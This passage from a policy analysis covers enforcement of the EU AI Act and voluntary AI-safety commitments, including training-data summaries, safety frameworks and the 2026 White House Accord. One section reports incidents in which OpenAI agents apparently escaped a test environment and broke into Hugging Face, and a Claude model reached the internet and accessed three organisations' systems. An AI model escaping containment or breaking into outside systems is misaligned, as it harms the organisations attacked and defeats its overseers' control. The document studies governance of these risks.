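Under the Act, a provider had to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it was developing a model with systemic risk. The AI Office collected information from these companies and held what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", meant to clarify the rules and improve how developers handle risk. The Commission describes the dialogues as its "first tool of choice". It said before August 2026 that they would continue, and that it might use its formal powers if they were not enough.

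Outsiders know that the dialogues took place but know very little about what they achieved. The Commission's description does not name the companies, give the number of models they notified, or describe any change a developer made as a result. Some of this secrecy is justified because a developer will discuss a weakness in its security more openly if hackers and competitors cannot read about it. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether a dialogue improved a company's practices or let the company stall.

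In July 2025 the Commission expected to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists during the year, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). It appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, when only two months of the year were left (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The AI Office was also short of specialists. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Agence Europe) reported that 40 people there worked on AI safety, well under the 100 that the chairs of the Code had wanted for its safety unit.

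The EU spent months asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model whose cyber capabilities had caused alarm, before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web. The EU did not yet have its enforcement powers, and until August a developer could lawfully have refused. Anthropic may have had other reasons for the delay, including American export controls on a model based on Mythos, so the case does not prove that a fine would have made it agree sooner.

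### The template for training summaries

The AI Office published its template for the training summary on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. The six-page form has three parts. In the first, the provider identifies itself, the model and the types of data it used. In the second, the provider describes its sources, with separate sections for public datasets, private datasets, data crawled from the web, user data, synthetic data generated by other AI models, and anything else. In the third, the provider explains how it respected rights holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

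The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". Open Future, a think tank that had proposed a stricter version, complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that the template accepts broad ranges instead of requiring exact figures for the size and composition of datasets.

Filling in such a form is a small job for a company that can train a frontier model. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate* (2026), an article on the website Tech Policy Press, makes this point, based on its finding that much smaller organisations had managed it. The risk of being sued is probably a bigger deterrent than the work. A list of sources can help a publisher or an author who wants to sue, so a developer that trained on disputed material has a reason to publish late or vaguely. A developer that used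 only open or licensed data has much less to fear.

### How researchers graded the first summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, turned the template into 242 questions, such as whether the provider's name is given and whether its contact details are. An evaluator scores each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient, then multiplies the score by a weight, because a list of data sources matters more than a phone number.

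Each question covers one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score. Accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score, meant to reflect whether a rights holder could act on the information. The researchers average the scores within each section of the form, then across the sections, and convert the result into a grade from A+ to F. They leave out questions that do not apply, so a developer that used no synthetic data is not marked down for omitting details about it.

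They found five documents to grade in January 2026.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

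Microsoft's document followed the structure of the template, but it had a different title, and the researchers were not sure that Microsoft meant it as the legal summary. In response to the template's question about the use of public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Phi-4 dates from 2024, so Microsoft did not have to publish a summary for it until August 2027.

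The grades measure the quality of a document and are weaker evidence of whether a company broke the law. Blankvoort and colleagues counted optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward companies that went further than they had to, so a summary can lose marks without breaching any requirement. The second evaluator checked the first one's scores instead of grading the document afresh, so the absence of recorded disagreements is weak evidence that other people would reach the same grades. Outsiders also cannot compare a summary with the data the developer used.

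### From five summaries to eighty

In January the researchers had looked first at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summary from any of them. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that month that they were still working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not reply. In March, OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published a summary. Some companies had written a paragraph or two about training data in other documents, which is not what the Act requires.

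By the summer this had changed. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes the situation on 7 August, five days after enforcement began. Two of the three researchers work at the lab, which is at Trinity College Dublin. The lab also keeps a running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, which had grown considerably by early December.

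| Date | Summaries found | Models listed as missing one | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | 66% |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 | 63% |

The number of summaries doubled in four months, but the share of lab-checked models with a summary did not rise. Developers kept releasing models, and the lab kept finding ones without a summary.

The increase in published summaries between March and August is the best evidence so far that the enforcement date matters more to large developers than the application date. Google and OpenAI have now published summaries for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, both released in late 2025. The Act required those summaries as soon as the models went on the market, but nobody could find them in March, so they were apparently more than two months late.

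Other explanations account for part of the jump. The template was new, and companies may have needed some months to agree internally on what to disclose. The Commission had also sent informal requests. The lab says it found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages almost by accident, so some summaries may have been online for a while before anyone noticed them. But Google's and OpenAI's own replies suggest that there were no summaries to find in January.

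### What the coverage figures leave out

The two percentages are less comparable than they look. The lab counts summaries for models that do not need one yet, but does not count such models as missing when they have no summary, which raises the share. At least twelve of the 80 summaries are for Microsoft models from before August 2025, such as Phi-1, released in 2023. Without those twelve, the December share falls to 68 out of 114, or 60%.

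The list of missing summaries is also incomplete. Alibaba, Baidu and Moonshot are not on the tracker, though all three have released general-purpose models, and GPT-5 is on neither list. If the lab added every model obtainable in the EU, coverage would probably fall further. The lab also asks readers to send it summaries it has missed, so part of the growth since August may come from better searching.

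The researchers could err in the other direction because they decide for themselves which models need their own summary. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers acknowledge that one document might cover both if Sol is a modified version of Luna, but they planned to treat such models as separate in future because both are advanced enough to carry systemic risk. Google's documents refer to broad families of models, and Google may think they cover several of the fourteen models the researchers list as missing.

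Maynard, in a personal blog post about the summaries, argues that the gaps have more to do with timing than defiance, because models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This is a fair objection to any count that ignores the legacy clause, but the lab's list of models without summaries already excludes those it thinks have the later deadline. The main dispute is over whether updates to older models also get the extra time. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* predicted that developers might present new versions as increments of old models to keep the later deadline. Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released three days after the cut-off as an update to an earlier model, is one of the models without a summary.

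In *Recommendations*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) proposed to the AI Office a central website for all the summaries, which would remove much of this uncertainty. The Act currently requires only that a developer publish the summary in the same context as the model, and OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act.

### What the summaries contain

Small and publicly funded developers get much better grades than the largest companies. By December the lab had graded 64 summaries. Thirteen scored B+ or higher for transparency, and they came from developers such as the French company Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, Germany's Aleph Alpha and the Polish digital ministry. Nothing from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI or Mistral scored above C+.

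Better intentions explain only part of the difference. Bria AI says that it trains only on licensed data, and the form requires relatively little detail about that. A project that sets out to build a fully open model will have kept a list of its sources from the beginning. Still, the comparison shows that an organisation with modest resources can complete the form well, so it is hard to blame the form for the large companies' results.

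The lab's August review found that most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but not which edition. The archive is released in dated editions, so nobody can look up which pages were in the training data without knowing the edition. The review also found that no developer had named specific websites, although the template asks which domains a developer's own crawlers visited. Some, including Mistral, did not give their crawlers' names, which website owners need to block them.

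Some summaries were also vaguely worded. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use a particular method to filter out illegal content, so readers cannot tell whether it filtered the data for the model in question. The summary for xAI's Grok did not mention removing images of child sexual abuse, even in the section on illegal content. None of the summaries mentioned the datasets at issue in current copyright lawsuits.

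The lab concluded that most providers were trying to "box-tick" their way out of the duty, but the documents alone cannot establish that motive. A cautious legal department would produce much the same text, because a precise statement about training data is easier to use against the company than a vague one. Whatever the motive, the documents produced so far contain little that rights holders can use. The average grade in August was about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

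### Signatories and other developers

The template binds everyone, so developers have the same duty to publish a training summary whether or not they signed the Code. The lab's December lists give little evidence that signatories take this duty more seriously, even though they have promised to cooperate with the AI Office.

| Developer | Signed the Code | Summaries found | Listed as missing | Transparency grades | Usefulness grades |
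|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20 | 1 | D to C+ | F to C |
| Anthropic | Yes | 9 | 6 | C to C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 7 | 4 | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Yes | 5 | 2 | C | C |
| Google | Yes | 2 | 14 | C+ | C |
| IBM | Yes | 0 | 4 | None | None |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 2 | 0 | C to C+ | C |
| Meta | No | 3 | 0 | C | D+ |
| ByteDance | No | 4 | 0 | C | D to D+ |
| Tencent | No | 1 | 0 | C+ | C |
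| DeepSeek | No | 1 | 0 | D+ | D+ |

The six full signatories in the table account for 31 of the 46 missing summaries. IBM was among the first companies to sign, yet the lab has found no summaries from it. Its Granite models are free to download, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open-source developers must publish a summary too. Meta, which did not sign, has published summaries of about the same quality as Anthropic's.

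The table suggests that a signature is a poor guide to how a company handles a duty outside the Code. It does not show that refusing to sign makes a company more compliant. Signatories release more of the models that the lab looks for, so they have more chances to miss one, and the zeros for Chinese developers partly reflect gaps in the missing list.

The Chinese developers also published late. In August the lab found only one Chinese summary, from MiniMax. By December ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek had published theirs, after the Commission gained its powers and began writing to companies, although they may also have been preparing new releases for the European market.

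### Compliance with the safety duties

No comparable count exists for the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. Public safety frameworks and model reports show that the companies test for some severe risks, but the AI Office sees fuller versions and does not publish its opinion of them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that even the AI Office may miss important choices, because a developer decides what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and does not have to disclose these as decisions. She mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the laboratories, much as American regulators keep examiners at large banks.

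Two failures became public in the last weeks before enforcement. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three organisations' systems. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, 2026) reports that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July.

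Both companies had signed the safety chapter of the Code and presumably had some contact with the AI Office during the year. The break-ins show that the companies' containment failed, but not that either had neglected its legal duties, since a developer can assess a risk competently and still be surprised. They also do not show how companies without such incidents behaved, because a developer that monitors its tests poorly would have less to disclose.

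### The Commission's first steps

The Commission made its first formal requests for information in the last week of August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quotes the commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, on two sets of letters. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Others got no letter because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

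The other letters, about copyright, went to more than 30 AI companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered its informal questions. The Commission's list of signatories had only 21 companies in September, so the letters must have reached well beyond them.

A company that ignores a formal request risks a second request and then a fine for not answering, a change from the year before. The Commission can impose this fine without proving that the company broke any other rule. Giving misleading answers and blocking an evaluation are also punishable in themselves, a Sidley Austin lawyer told The Next Web.

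In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026), Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology urged the Commission not to spend all its resources on cyberattacks and loss of control, because she feared it would let headlines determine its priorities. The copyright letters show that it did not spend all its resources on those two risks, though discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights were not among the subjects Virkkunen described. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, worried in the same article that the US government would see enforcement as an attack on American business. President Trump had threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under the Digital Markets Act. A developer estimating its chance of punishment therefore has to consider both the Commission's power to fine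 an American company and its willingness to do so.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

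The companies may have a strong defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers have argued that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents, since both happened during tests. But the exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. The companies can argue that they never meant to test in the real world and that the agents got there by escaping, to which the Commission can reply that the agents attacked real organisations, whatever the plan was.

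The Commission may also have a way around the argument. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If a model was already on sale, or went on sale later, its provider had to assess what the model might do, and an escape during testing is evidence of how well it did so. The Commission would then be examining the product and using the test only as evidence. If this approach fails, developers will know that the Act leaves them largely free until release, even though some of the most serious incidents so far happened before then.

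### Whether fines can reach the first year

The break-ins happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines, so it matters whether that power covers earlier conduct. The procedural rules, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), give the Commission five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues or recurs, the five years start when it ends.

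A continuing breach is therefore the simplest case. A developer that released a model in October 2025 and still has no summary for it in December 2026 is breaking the law, and the Commission can fine it at least for the months since August 2026.

It is less certain that the Commission could fine a breach that ended before enforcement began. Suppose the developer published the missing summary in July 2026, nine months late. The five-year time limit would not have run out, but it does not itself give the Commission the power to fine. The developer would argue that EU law forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time, and that legislators had deliberately delayed the fines. The Commission could answer that the duty was already binding and that the maximum fine had been public since 2024. The procedural rules do not settle the question, and no court has had the chance to. The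 developer's argument looks stronger, because the delay would have had little purpose if the Commission could wait out the year and then punish every breach in it.

On this reading, a company that fixed its breaches by 1 August 2026 would face no enforcement for the year before, which fits the rush to publish summaries ahead of that date. For OpenAI and Anthropic, much depends on what the Commission accuses them of. An escape in July ended before enforcement began, but inadequate security or a poor risk assessment may have continued into August and beyond, so the Commission would have good reason to base its case on those failings.

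### South Korea's suspended fines

South Korea also let duties begin before fines. Its AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT announced that for at least a year it would impose no fines and would investigate only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations.

The Act leaves much of its detail to a presidential decree. Under the decree, developers have safety duties when training uses more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's original threshold for systemic risk. The ministry took comments on the draft until 22 December 2025, a month before the duties began. Companies therefore had very little time to work from a final text, which is the best argument for the suspension.

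Startup Alliance, a Korean organisation that supports start-ups, surveyed 101 AI start-ups in December 2025 and found that only 2% had a system in place for complying with the law. The rest were split almost evenly between those that did not know the law well and those that knew it but had not prepared enough. The answers are self-reported, come from a group with an interest in lighter rules, and do not cover the large developers. The survey also took place before the law took effect, so it cannot show whether the suspension led any companies to delay their preparations.

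The suspension probably changes less for a large developer than the European one did. The maximum fine under the Korean Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000, whereas a European fine of 3% of worldwide turnover can run to billions of dollars. A large company that complies in Korea is more likely to do so for its reputation, its customers or its relations with the government than to avoid the fine. The sum is more serious for a start-up, so the suspension's open-ended wording matters. European developers knew the exact day the Commission's powers would begin, but a Korean start-up knows only that fines will not come before January 2027 and may reasonably hope for longer.

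## Voluntary commitments made before binding rules

South Korean developers already have a law, although nobody can fine them under it yet. AI companies have also made promises to governments before any binding law covered the subject. In some cases the government presented the promise as a temporary substitute for a law it was still writing, while in others it was not planning a law.

### Why a firm promises before it must

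Most theories of voluntary action come from environmental policy, where companies have often cut pollution further than the law required. The best-known motive is to avoid regulation. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, a survey found that Americans trusted the chemical industry about as little as the tobacco industry. The chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a safety programme that every member had to join. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003), the economist Thomas Lyon writes that the industry wanted to regain public trust and prevent excessive government intervention.

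A company may also volunteer because it wants a stricter law. DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but its patents had expired and its profit margins were low. In 1988 it promised to stop making them by 1999. Two years later governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and DuPont gained the most because it was well ahead in developing substitutes. Lyon argues that its promise persuaded governments because it showed, more credibly than any lobbyist could have, that a ban would cost less than they had thought. A developer that already publishes a safety framework can influence a law on such frameworks in the same way, and its rivals then have to catch up.

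Even without a law, a developer that tests its models for months before release loses time to competitors that don't, so it has a reason to seek a joint commitment. Innes and Sam (2008) list other motives from environmental research, such as avoiding boycotts, avoiding future liability and getting fewer inspections. AI companies also compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety, and large customers want suppliers they can defend to their own boards. Some executives also worry about the harm AI could cause. One safety framework can serve all these purposes, so outsiders can rarely tell from the document why a company wrote it.

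### When a modest promise prevents a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains how a promise can keep a law from being proposed. Companies first decide how much to do voluntarily. Citizens see the result and decide whether to spend money and effort campaigning for a law. If they campaign, both sides lobby and the legislature sets a standard. Companies foresee this, so they do just enough at the start that a campaign isn't worth the trouble.

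Suppose a full set of safety measures would be worth 10 to the public and cost the industry 9. Campaigning for a law that requires all of them would cost the public 6. If companies do nothing, the campaign leaves the public better off by 4 (10 − 6), so it goes ahead. If companies first adopt measures worth 4 to the public, a law would add only 6, which no longer exceeds the cost of the campaign. Companies can choose the cheapest measures, which might cost them 3, and avoid a law that would have cost them 9.

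The public loses nothing in this example, because it gets measures worth 4 without campaigning, the same as its net gain from winning the law. Lyon makes this point in Regulation and adds that citizens keep the resources they saved and can still campaign later if the industry does too little.

How much companies must promise depends on how serious the threat of a citizens' campaign is. If a campaign costs 2, companies must promise measures worth 8. If it costs 6 and has an even chance of success, its expected gain is only 5, so citizens will not start it and companies need not promise anything.

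Data on toxic chemicals support the theory. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their toxic releases more where the threat had grown. Membership is an imperfect measure, since people who join such groups may also pressure companies as customers or neighbours.

The example assumes the public can see what companies have done. If campaigners believe the measures are worth 4 but companies carry out only half of them, the public gets 2 and still has no law. American factories have to report their toxic releases, so a broken promise about pollution shows up in the figures. Promises about AI are much harder to check, and they often don't specify what would count as keeping them.

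### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and help people recognise AI-generated images and sound. The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues.

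In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether each of the 16 companies had kept its commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording, which would also have made it hard for a company to know when it had done enough.

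The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and sound | 92% | Half the companies make no such models and got the points automatically; the other half averaged 84% |
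| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The paper also gives 22.9% for the security of model weights, but only the lower figure fits the scores it reports for individual companies.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could keep the others without saying so, and describing its security in detail might help thieves. These reasons for not disclosing are weaker for rewards for reporting flaws, which work only if people know about them.

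A high score also does not show that the promise changed a company's behavior. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would have done anyway to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government, and such sharing has much less commercial benefit. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, fit each company's role in the industry, and include a report after a period such as six months.

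### From Seoul to published safety frameworks

The next major set of promises came in May 2024, when 16 companies at an AI summit in Seoul agreed to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and outsiders could check whether they did. Four more companies joined later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such documents, so the commitments mostly spread a practice that the leading developers had begun.

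Twelve of the 20 companies published a framework by the deadline. The other eight missed it: IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. xAI published only a draft in time, and took about six months to release the final version it had promised within three. None of these companies faced a penalty. Still, a public deadline for a single document seems to have worked better than the vaguer promises of 2023, since several companies published their frameworks in the last days before the summit.

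The frameworks commit companies to fairly little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if one company matched the best on every criterion |
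|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

As the last column shows, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. Companies therefore have room to improve even if a young industry cannot be expected to match nuclear power. The gap between the median and best practice is widest in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries without waiting for new science. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail anything like a chief risk officer.

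No company scored above 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. Companies also kept their discretion over the most expensive decisions. They wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and outsiders cannot show that a company has broken such a promise.

These results do not necessarily contradict the earlier comparison with the draft EU Code, also led by Stelling, which found that at least five companies' documents covered most of the Code's safety measures. That study only looked for relevant passages, while this one graded them against a demanding standard. Both rely on documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down.

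Some frameworks also became weaker over time. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification. They point out that without a log of changes, outsiders can hardly tell whether a company is making a sensible adjustment or backing away from its commitments.

### Pledges that were to lead to a law

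The EU and Canada each asked companies to start following a particular law before it was binding. The European Commission's AI Pact opened for signature in September 2024, after the AI Act had entered into force but before its first duties applied. More than 100 companies signed at first, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, and the number later passed 200. Meta and Apple were not among the first signatories.

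Participants promised to adopt a strategy for managing AI and working towards compliance, to identify which of their systems were likely to count as high-risk, and to improve their staff's knowledge of AI. More than half also made optional pledges, for example to label deepfakes. The Commission described the pledges as non-binding and did not audit them. No study appears to have compared signatories with similar companies that did not sign.

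The Pact suited companies that wanted to prepare without guessing what the detailed rules would require, because its core pledges covered only inexpensive work that would be useful under almost any version of them. When the EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026, a signatory could slow down without breaking its pledge, because it had promised to work towards compliance but not to finish by a certain date.

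Canada's government published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023, to apply until Parliament could pass the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Cohere, the country's best-known developer of language models, was among the first to sign, along with BlackBerry and Telus. Signatories promised to assess their systems' risks, test them against attack, publish information about their limits, and monitor them after release. Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, publicly refused to sign, saying Canada needed builders more than referees.

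The bill that contained the act lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament suspended. The code had no inspector, no duty to report and no penalties, and there was now no law on the way to replace it. The forestalling theory does not explain the bill's failure well, since the bill had drawn criticism from several sides and lapsed because of a political crisis unrelated to AI. But the case shows a risk for a government that relies on a temporary code. Companies can go on citing their signatures after the planned law has failed, even though nobody has checked whether they kept their commitments.

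### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their capabilities, regardless of what competitors did. This was one of the most demanding promises in the industry. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may become less safe. It said that by stopping, it would also lose its ability to study the most advanced models. It had hoped its policy would encourage similar commitments from rivals and eventually laws, but governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness. Anthropic also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company could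 not achieve some of the strongest protections by itself, such as security against the best-resourced states.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. It also kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it is ahead of its competitors and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

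Critics replied that the old promise was valuable because it would hold even when keeping it was expensive, and that a company that will stop only if it is already ahead has given up much less. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment setting off an alarm. Stelling and colleagues had warned a few months earlier that if companies judge their own risks relative to their competitors', the whole industry can lower its standards.

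Anthropic's argument about competition is sound if rivals really would continue, but it applied just as well in 2023, when the company made the promise. Anthropic now seems to expect a greater disadvantage from keeping it and to have less hope that others will follow. The company did publish its reasons, as the Seoul text requires. It had also agreed in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. But companies set those thresholds themselves, so the new policy does not clearly breach that commitment.

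According to the forestalling theory, companies keep a promise because breaking it would revive the campaign for a law. That threat was weak in early 2026 because the federal government opposed new AI rules. The theory only partly fits Anthropic, because the company had publicly supported California's law on safety frameworks. A developer that finds it too expensive to restrain itself alone has good reason to want a law that restrains all developers.

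### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and ensure that the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

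The Accord had no dates. The companies agreed on some in early December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
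| Bring minimum standards for these controls into effect inside the company | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

Audit and board oversight were among the weakest parts of the published frameworks, so a company that fully carried out these commitments would be doing something new. The dates also make it easy to see whether a company has missed the first steps, but Stan notes that the commitments set no date for the auditors to finish. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. They write the minimum standards and choose the auditors, who report to the companies' own boards. A company could therefore meet every deadline with weak standards and a narrow audit, and the public might never find out.

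The Accord resembles the programmes that governments sponsor when they cannot or will not legislate. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argued that these may be weak tools, used when political opposition has ruled out something stronger. For example, when the Clinton administration gave up its proposed energy tax in 1993, it turned to subsidies and voluntary energy-saving programmes. Lyon later warned in *Regulation* that such programmes can also make laws less likely, because an industry fights a bill harder if it expects the alternative to be a mild programme.

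In 2026 the main opposition to new rules came from the administration. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance stressed its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. But the companies still faced legal threats. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) points out that state and federal drafts already included internal controls and outside audits. Signing the Accord may therefore have helped the companies argue that Congress had no need to act. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as evidence that the companies had accepted responsibility.

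The Accord creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The News International found no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. The text leaves room for later laws or regulations but does not oblige the government to propose any. Without them, the government can apply only informal pressure, such as criticizing a company publicly or threatening to buy from another supplier.

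Other laws still apply to the companies that signed the Accord. A few states have made safety frameworks legally binding, and American law also forbids companies to deceive consumers or investors. A signatory that has not hired an auditor by 31 December has broken its promise but faces no penalty under the Accord. If it falsely tells its investors that it has hired one, it could be taken to court.

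## Laws that let companies write or interpret their own duties

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and penalizes them if they depart from it, but does not set the framework's contents. The company's own text therefore supplies the detail that codes and standards supply under the AI Act. Under New York City's law on hiring software, employers decide for themselves whether they have any duties at all.

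### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any used in later fine-tuning (reproduced in the legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heaviest duties fall on developers that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

These large developers must publish a framework that describes their approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and risks from using models internally. The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new model, large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential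 summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

Only the Attorney General can sue under these provisions. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and a company commits a violation if it breaks its own framework.

No state body routinely checks whether developers do what they have written. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators removed the audits to address opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation who the law covers. Trade associations including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had asked for amendments, while Anthropic supported the bill. The final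 text protects employees who report violations, and the state depends largely on them, journalists and campaigners to learn of breaches.

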